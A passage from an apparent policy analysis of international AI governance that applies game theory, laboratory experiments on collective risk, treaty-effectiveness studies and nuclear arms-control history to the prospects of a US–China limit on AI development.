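If cheating goes undetected for k periods, the cheat collects 5 in each of them before the punishment begins, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5.

| Periods before discovery (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
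|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ at which restraint holds | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Ordinary impatience isn't much of an obstacle to meeting this condition. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year has a δ of 0.95, and by this formula it would keep the agreement even if cheating stayed hidden for 13 years. Arms control between patient states should therefore be easy, but two features of AI change the calculation.

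One is fast progress, which lowers the weight a government puts on next year because that weight includes the chance that the relationship will still exist in its present form. If a government sees a 30% chance each year that AI will transform the contest and make old bargains worthless, its δ falls from 0.95 to about 0.67, and the longest tolerable delay in detection falls from 13 years to about 20 months. Fast progress also lets a cheat gain more before it is caught. Raising T from 5 to 9 raises the right-hand side of the condition from 0.5 to 0.75, which shortens the tolerable delay further, to about eight months.

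A cheat might also gain a decisive lead. Suppose there is a probability q that, by the time it is discovered, the cheat is too far ahead for anyone to punish and so keeps getting 5 forever. The condition for cooperation then becomes δ^k × (1 − q) ≥ 0.5. With k = 4 and q = 0.25, δ has to be at least 0.90. Once q passes one half, no amount of patience is enough. Inspections help by shortening k, but they have to shorten it enough to keep q small.

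*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model that runs continuously instead of in rounds. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk continues during a pause until safety research has caught up.

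In the main case studied, companies respond only to the current state of the race. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, only pacing, which means moving in step with safety research, is an equilibrium. In between, both are possible, as in the stag hunt. Pacing means giving up some growth in profits, so two equal companies do better by pacing together than by racing together only if the risk is greater than the growth they give up. For example, if joint racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety moves at half of full speed, pacing lowers growth by 10 percentage points. Pacing is then better only if racing carries the equivalent of a constant disaster risk of more than about 10% a year.

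Fudenberg and Koh also let companies hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deployment. The longer that time, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies in their model care only about lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier if the players also cared about the harm to everyone else. But a lead in the model raises profits and never lets a company force its rival out of the race, so they may understate how tempting a lead would be to a state.

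### From two states to many

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts the benefits that countries share by how their efforts combine. Some, like those from cutting greenhouse gases, depend on total effort, since a tonne saved anywhere counts the same. Others depend on the single best effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everybody is safe. The last kind depends on the weakest link. Smallpox was a threat everywhere until the last country with cases eliminated it.

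AI involves all of these. A method for making advanced models safe would be a best-effort good if its inventor shared it. The amount of fraud committed with AI depends roughly on how much every country does to fight it. A ban on a capability that could endanger the whole world is a weakest-link good. If 20 states each comply with probability 0.95, independently of one another, all of them comply only 36% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require each state to be 99.5% reliable. If only two states could build the capability, 95% reliability would be enough for a 90% chance of full compliance. A ban is therefore far more plausible while few actors can break it.

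The last country with smallpox usually wanted to be rid of the disease too, and other countries could pay for vaccination if it was poor. The last country outside an AI ban, however, might be holding out because it wants the capability. A single holdout can therefore defeat an AI ban, as in a weakest-link game, and countries can also have an incentive to defect, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

No world government exists to force states to join a treaty or stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) therefore looks for treaties that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. A simple model of this kind has 20 identical states. A state that holds back loses 10 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b. Members hold back only if they gain as a group, so a treaty needs at least 10/b members to work.

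| Benefit to each state from one state's restraint (b) | Members in a stable treaty | Gain per member | Gain per state if all 20 held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 0.2 | 2 |

In the top row, three states hold back. None of them leaves, because the other two would then no longer find restraint worthwhile and would stop. A fourth state gets 12 from their restraint without holding back itself, and would get only 6 by joining. The treaty in the bottom row is much larger, but that is because there is little to gain and every member is needed. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty tends to attract many members only when it achieves little more than states would have managed without it.

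A treaty can avoid this problem by changing the payoffs, as the ozone treaty did by restricting trade with non-members. For AI, refusing to sell chips to outsiders might have the same effect as long as members control the supply. States also differ widely. A treaty with three members would fail for greenhouse gases, but it might cover nearly everyone able to train a frontier model.

Before anyone can enforce an agreement, the parties have to settle its terms. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. A state that cares about the future has more to lose from a breakdown, so it is less likely to cheat. It will also live with the terms for longer, which makes it worth holding out for better ones. If a better deal is worth 1 extra in every period, its total value is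 2 when the discount factor δ is 0.5 and 10 when δ is 0.9. At the higher value, each side may prolong the talks in the hope that the other gives in.

A ceiling on AI with no end date would raise the stakes because it could make the gap between the United States and China permanent. Governments might agree more easily to a ceiling that lapses after three years, but near the end of the term each would have less future cooperation to lose by cheating. They may likewise reach a first deal on a compute threshold more easily if it must be renegotiated every few years, but each later deal may be easier to break.

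### Races in which safety costs speed

The models so far mostly treat racing as a single choice, but others let each competitor decide how much safety to give up for speed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

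The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Race | Teams know nobody's skill, even their own | Teams know only their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility both make these races more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that public information about teams' skill can also increase the danger. When everyone's skill is public, two closely matched teams both cut safety to get ahead. When skill is private, only a weak team takes big risks, and it wins only if its rivals are also weak. This complicates the case for transparency, which is nearly always proposed as a remedy for AI races.

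This result depends partly on assuming that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. It defines "decisiveness" as how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and 65% when it is 6. In a more decisive race, a state gains more by cutting corners, and in most cases the risk is greater.

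States compete less when public information reveals a wide gap in capabilities, and harder when it reveals a narrow one. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer if decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the damage that ignorance of a rival's progress can do. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The researchers use the launch of Sputnik as the opposite case, in which public proof that the rivals were close set off a race.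 They chose both cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

Fudenberg and Koh find that transparency helps because companies in their model can respond to what they see. If one company speeds up, its rival can do the same, and that prospect discourages the first from trying. In the two models of corner-cutting, each team sets its safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt it to take more risk. An AI agreement would benefit from inspectors who report whether each side is within the limit. It could suffer if they also revealed exactly how close the two sides were to a breakthrough, at least if a small lead might decide the race.

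According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that lags behind its rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided it is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. The danger comes from a laggard that is both capable and very hostile. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side loses something by leaving, so the pact can enforce itself. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

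Emery-Xu and colleagues classify ways to govern technology by who governs and at what stage. They consider only four international options potentially viable for states' military use of advanced AI, each of which changes a different part of the race.

| Option | Effect on the race | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | Fewer competitors | States that already have the technology can go on racing |
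| Limits with intrusive monitoring, by states or an international body | Same competitors, each under a cap | Great powers have not accepted such monitoring before |
| International monopoly | A single shared developer | States give up some sovereignty |
| Hegemony | One winner | Everyone else depends on the winner's restraint |

Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a cap, and many scholars and policymakers favoured one for atomic energy in the 1940s. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible for AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a monopoly removes the rivalry, but the states would have to trust one another enough to merge their projects, and states with that much trust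 would be unlikely to be racing.

### Experiments with a shared danger

Real people are sometimes more cooperative than these models predict and sometimes less, and economists have tested how groups behave when they face a common danger. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the standard design. Students played in groups of six, and each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

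Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. A player who contributed a fair share of €20 to a successful group kept the other €20. At 10% risk, a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, so it made sense not to contribute. At 90%, a player who paid nothing and whose group failed could expect to keep only €4, yet half the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly. Belief in a severe danger made cooperation much more likely but did not guarantee it.

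These students knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't know where the threshold for catastrophe is, and found that cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, and groups still nearly always avoided it.

Barrett and Dannenberg later varied the width of the uncertainty about the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes their experiment in detail. Groups of ten had to buy enough poker chips together to reach a threshold. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip returned €0.05 to each player, and everyone lost €15 if the group fell short. Ten groups played each version.

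| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

The value of one more chip to its buyer explains the sharp drop. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The whole group gains €2, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a range of 140 to 160, a chip is worth €0.80 to its buyer, which is still less than it costs. With a range of 145 to 155, the value rises to €1.55, so buying is worthwhile for a selfish player who trusts the others to do their part.

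For AI, nobody can say within 10%, or even within a factor of ten, how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Appeals to a shared catastrophe may therefore be less persuasive than they seem, because each government can tell itself that one more training run will probably be safe. A treaty can set a precise limit, such as the 10^24 operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But crossing that limit would not immediately cause a catastrophe, as crossing the threshold did for the students, so a government would have only the other parties' reaction to fear.

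Better warning might help, as Wagman's proposal for agreed brakes assumes. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people at an Australian university. In their version of Milinski and colleagues' game, players made non-binding proposals and pledges. Each player had $40, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of what its members had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that the range had narrowed.

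| Information about the threshold | Average paid in by a group | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning raised contributions, even though they had already begun to fall. With only ten groups in each version, the increase from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the warned groups passed $132, the point at which they were certain to escape, though $22 from each member would have been enough. A warning about AI would probably be closer to the vague one, which made no clear difference. Evaluators can show that a model is better at hacking than the last one, but they are far from being able to say how many more steps are safe.

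Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues on unequal burdens. A computer made three of the six players pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Once the players could choose, those who had kept their money continued to pay less. Letting everyone announce pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of success, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference and the poorer players believed them. Latecomers to AI might want a similar promise if they think the leaders have been free to develop it without restrictions.

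Experiments in which students play for about $20 can show which features of a bargain matter, because the experimenter changes one feature at a time. Several laboratories have found that an uncertain threshold reduces cooperation, and nothing suggests that governments are exempt from the same logic. The success rates don't carry over to governments, because students have no voters, generals or intelligence services, cannot inspect the other players or punish them after the game, and lose nothing by giving up a lead. Negotiators also have years to talk, while the students had two or three announcements.

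### Playing at an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 172 pairs of participants in something closer to an AI race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

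Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose unsafe development, even when the maximum risk was 90%. In an analysis not planned in advance, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move. In the fullest model, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one.

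The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made unsafe choices less likely when both players had just played safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who cut corners in this game also endangered only their own winnings, whereas a loss of control over advanced AI would hurt both sides, and the hope of mutual restraint rests on that shared danger. The players' imitation of each other is still a warning, because one side's shortcut, or a false report of one, could lead to escalating corner-cutting that neither side wanted.

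People with knowledge of AI policy have also acted out such races in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Katzke and Futerman report that the states behind in the race regularly turn to direct military conflict with the leader because, without an earlier treaty, they see the leader's AI as a threat to their existence. Role-players can think of moves that a two-by-two table leaves out. Sabotage and war are important examples because they give a laggard that can attack an alternative to both racing and holding back. But how often players choose these moves is poor evidence of how often governments would, because the game's designers decide how powerful AI becomes and what each side knows about it, and players don't suffer the consequences of war.

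## Statistical studies of whether treaties work

States have signed more than 250,000 treaties, so researchers can also ask how often treaties have changed what governments did. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) combined decades of statistical work on that question in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They found that treaties on trade and finance usually achieved their aims and that other kinds had no measurable benefit on average. Very little of their evidence concerns weapons, though, and such averages are hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to sign.

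### Pooling 82 studies

In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which the team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Only 82 of these reported enough detail to be pooled, so the averages are based on the 199 estimates in those studies, which cover 53 treaties.

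The studies measured things as different as child labour, torture and trade, so the team needed a common scale. In *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (2016), Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues planned to divide each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which shows how large the effect is. On that scale, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The team instead converted the results to Z-statistics, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is.

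A high Z-statistic means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the result, but the effect may still be small. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 3%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and another cuts military spending by 20%, with a standard error of 15 points. Their Z-statistics are 3 and 1.3. Only the first exceeds the usual threshold for significance, about 2, even though the second effect may be much larger. Economists have trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries every year, whereas an arms treaty may have only two members. The method may therefore make trade treaties look better partly because there is more data on them.

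The table combines the results with the counts in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy area | Treaties evaluated | Treaties with enforcement | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | In the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | None measurable |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | None measurable in any of the four areas |

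Some treaties were even associated with worse outcomes. The studies found more child labour and no improvement in health after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. However, almost every country has ratified that convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members. Studies of the Convention Against Torture contradict each other. One found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another found that they were more likely to.

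Later work supports the trade result, with some qualifications. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The estimates vary widely and some are negative, but the average effect on trade is positive and statistically significant. Drabek and Iwasaki examined 1,099 estimates of how treaties affect foreign investment and also found positive averages, but the results were less clear after they adjusted for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive findings.

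For the other areas, "no measurable effect" could mean that the treaties failed or that the data were too poor to show their effects. Poirier and Hoffman allow for both. The evidence is especially thin for security, the area closest to AI. Hoffman and colleagues designed the review around health and its social causes, a broad category that includes armed conflict, trade and human rights. Technology control was not one of their policy areas, so a study of whether a treaty had slowed the spread of a missile technology would have qualified only if the reviewers thought it was relevant to something like armed conflict.

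### The evidence for enforcement

Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features of treaty design: transparency (members share information), oversight (somebody monitors members), complaints (somebody rules on grievances) and enforcement. Poirier, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, defines enforcement as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. In the other areas, enforcement was the only one of the four features associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in those areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without it.

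Two treaties are weak evidence for such strong advice. Outside trade and finance, the only treaties with enforcement were two of the five environmental ones, and they may have differed from the rest in many other ways. None of the 28 treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian crises or maritime issues had enforcement, so these data cannot show how it would affect an arms agreement. The better argument for penalties comes from game theory, in which reassurance alone cannot sustain an agreement that each side wants to break.

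The lack of any benefit from oversight is only a weak reason to doubt AI treaties, even though nearly every proposal for one relies on inspections. Oversight of a human rights treaty often means that a committee reads reports written by the governments it is supposed to be checking, which is different from letting foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre.

Hoffman and colleagues found the largest effects when researchers evaluated a treaty at signing, much smaller effects after ratification, and none after the treaty came into force. Poirier suggests that negotiations, with the news coverage and contact between officials they bring, might matter more than legal enforcement several years later. Another possibility is that governments changed their minds first and signed as a result.

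### States sign what they already meant to do

Suppose ten countries could build a dangerous system. Six have no plans to build it and sign a ban, while the other four refuse to sign and build it. Comparing members with non-members would make the ban look perfectly effective, even though all ten countries did what they would have done without it.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this problem against what they call the managerial school. Its members had observed that states nearly always keep their treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that most violations result from vague wording or weak administration, and that help and discussion work better than penalties.

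Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a district that made no cuts, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise choose treaties they will find easy to keep.

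The important measure is therefore how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done, which Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts require longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

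Many Cold War arms agreements were shallow by this standard. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. Trade agreements became deeper over time, and their enforcement became stronger. GATT members used sanctions only once, whereas a WTO member that wins a dispute may retaliate unless every member objects. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s required deep arms cuts but had no penalties, and several states cheated on the size of their ships. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected.

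The best evidence against Downs and colleagues comes from the end of the Cold War. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, and START I cut the warheads it covered by about 40%, although neither treaty provided for formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody can say what weapons it would have built without the treaties. That reply is more convincing for START I than for the INF Treaty, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. Each side could also punish cheating informally, by leaving the treaty and rearming.

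Researchers have tried to correct for selection statistically. *Do treaties constrain or screen?* (von Stein 2005) judges a treaty by whether its members would have complied less if they had not signed. A treaty that merely "screens" shows which states were going to comply anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) replies that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and disputes von Stein's statistical method. The disagreement shows how much an estimate can depend on assumptions about why states signed.

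### Treaties that take on the hardest problems

Selection can also make a useful treaty look useless. People in hospital are less healthy than people outside, but the hospital usually isn't the cause. Similarly, governments tend to negotiate when a problem is already serious or getting worse. If two rivals would have doubled their arsenals without a treaty but increase them by only 20% with one, a simple before-and-after comparison makes the treaty look like a failure.

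Which countries join a treaty can also affect how well it appears to work. Washington Monthly reports a finding that countries in human rights treaties commit more abuses than countries outside them. The political scientist Yonatan Lupu estimated governments' underlying preferences with a method developed for members of the US Congress, and concluded that the pattern probably comes from which countries join. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign for the diplomatic rewards and expect few consequences if they break their promises.

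The averages Hoffman and colleagues report may be too high for some treaties and too low for others. Countries that were already opening their markets may have been more eager to join GATT, which would exaggerate its effect on trade. Rivals in an arms race have the most need for an arms treaty, which would hide some of its effect. Researchers cannot settle the matter by randomly assigning treaties to countries, as they would with a drug.

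### What arms agreements contain

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days analysing the centre's data. Two of the resulting analyses look at how states have checked compliance. Both are quick first looks that describe what the agreements provide for and do not measure whether the agreements worked.

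Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, someone with rights of access verifies what states report. At the second, states report on themselves without verification. At the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The fourth level, no oversight at all, was the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements.

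States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor, which left the American and Russian nuclear arsenals without formal monitoring. Wan, Tefera and colleagues think that strict verification requires both sides to trust each other while also feeling vulnerable, and that the time when they did has passed. The dates are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because states also had less reason to negotiate new treaties on subjects that the 1990s agreements already covered, such as chemical weapons.

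Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, asked whether states insist on stricter verification for more dangerous weapons. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of ways to check compliance and the depth of inspectors' access counted most, followed by whether inspections happen automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. Inspectors' independence and provisions for remote monitoring, such as by satellite, counted less.

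| Agreement | What it covers | Verification score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet land-based missiles of shorter range | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.8 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.8 |
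| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, scored about half as much as the Open Skies Treaty. Wan, Miars and colleagues themselves chose how much each of the six features counted toward the score, but the results were similarly mixed when they weighted all six equally.

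They attribute the highest scores to symmetry, since Washington and Moscow each had the incentive and the power to demand strict inspections of the other. The Iran deal fits this explanation poorly. Seven countries negotiated it, but inspectors went only to Iran, which accepted them in exchange for sanctions relief. Strict verification may therefore be possible between unequal parties if the weaker one gets enough in return.

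The scores also bear on the argument about depth. START I and the INF Treaty required some of the largest cuts and strictest inspections in the history of arms control. The Seabed Treaty banned something few states wanted to do, so it needed little checking. Some of the agreements without oversight may be weak because they lack it, while others may have required very little.

### From an average to one AI agreement

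Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable average effect in five of the six policy areas, which is a good reason not to assume that an AI treaty would change behaviour just because governments signed it. Their findings do not give the treaty's chance of success. An average near zero can combine treaties that helped with others that did nothing or did harm, so the result does not mean that five in six treaties failed.

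An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would also be unlike most of the 53 treaties. Its success would depend mainly on two countries, and its supporters want inspections far more intrusive than those of any human rights convention. The nearest precedents are the American–Soviet missile treaties, which are too few for a statistical study to show much.

Poirier reports that treaties with fewer than about five members seemed to do better than those with hundreds, and suggests that this may be because members of small groups already think alike. The finding might encourage governments to start an AI treaty with a small group, but the United States and China do not think alike. Trade treaties are also only a partial model. A country that breaks a trade treaty can expect others to shut out its exports, and chip suppliers could make a similar threat to enforce an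 AI treaty. But a trade treaty gives its members more of what they want, whereas an AI treaty would require them to give up a capability they may want very much.

Downs and colleagues offer a more useful test for a proposed AI agreement, which is to ask what each party would do without it. If no company planned to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, every company would comply with a ceiling at that level, but the ceiling would delay nothing. The ceiling of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose would require a very large change from what the parties would otherwise do, so they would be strongly tempted to break it.

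Statistical studies might detect little effect from an agreement that succeeded. If every country able to build a dangerous system joined, researchers would have no similar non-members to compare them with. If the agreement delayed such a system by two years and then collapsed, a comparison made ten years later could find no difference between members and non-members, even if two years had been enough time to prepare.

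## How nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals were controlled

Nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals have both stayed more contained than almost anyone expected. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, though an American president once warned that 15 to 25 might, and the world has nearly stopped making the chemicals. Treaties were important in both cases, but so were alliances, threats, payments and cheap substitutes, and not all of these would be available for AI.

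### The failed plan of 1946

In early 1946 a group of American consultants, guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would have controlled the plants and materials needed to make bombs. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants relied more on this monopoly than on inspections. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto.

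Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons first and agree on how to check compliance afterwards. The risk during the transition would then have fallen on the United States, which would have given up its bombs before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Baruch's plan put the risk on the Soviet Union, which would have accepted international control while the United States still had bombs. On 31 December ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

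Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. In November 1946 he approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals, after the Americans had attacked them for leaving it out. But Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his.

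Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of US-Soviet negotiations over nuclear weapons "overdetermined", since the two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. They add that the American administration had lost hope by mid-1946. Neither government wanted mutual restraint on terms the other could accept, so better inspections alone would not have produced an agreement.

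A former adviser to the French delegation recalls in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union made a proposal in 1947 very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers took another 21 years to agree on such a treaty, and by then Britain, France, China and Israel also had nuclear weapons.

### Forecasts of many more nuclear states

In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, reviews the early forecasts. The table compares some of them with what happened.

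| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1949 | Soviet bomb most likely by mid-1953 | Soviet test in 1949 |
| President Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 states might have the capability by the 1970s | Seven by 1974, counting India |
| Defense Secretary McNamara, 1963 | Eight named states might get the bomb by 1973 | Two of them did: China and Israel |
| CIA, after India's 1974 test | Ten more states had the potential and the incentive | Three more since: Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea |

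The first forecast underestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread, and the later ones greatly overestimated it. Robichaud argues that forecasters erred because they treated the obstacles as technical. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. Many countries later became able to make them but chose not to. Of McNamara's eight, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built a bomb, and South Africa built six and dismantled them.

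These forecasts were wrong, which is a reason not to assume that AI must spread because it can. But governments had to act to prevent what was forecast, and they applied some of the pressure because the forecasts alarmed them.

### What the 1968 treaty exchanged

Washington and Moscow began serious negotiations in 1965. They were rivals almost everywhere, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, in the study Hatz cites on the Baruch Plan, argue that the two countries could cooperate only once each was vulnerable to the other's weapons. By then, an agreement no longer required the Soviet Union to accept permanent inferiority, as it would have in 1946.

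The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them. The other members promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

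Robichaud compares the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out until 1992, and several countries with weapons programmes also refused to join. India's test in 1974 led the main exporters to list equipment they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections, and to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The treaty had 46 members before its first review conference in 1975 and 91 by the time the conference met.

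The nuclear regime controlled plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A bomb needs one or the other, and few plants can make either. The regime depended mainly on the United States, the Soviet Union and a small group of exporters. Even so, it took about thirty years after Hiroshima to build a system of treaty, inspections and export rules that could seriously slow a determined state.

### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

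The IAEA's inspectors work rather like auditors. A government declares its nuclear material, and the operator of each plant keeps records of what arrives and leaves. Inspectors measure the stock and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

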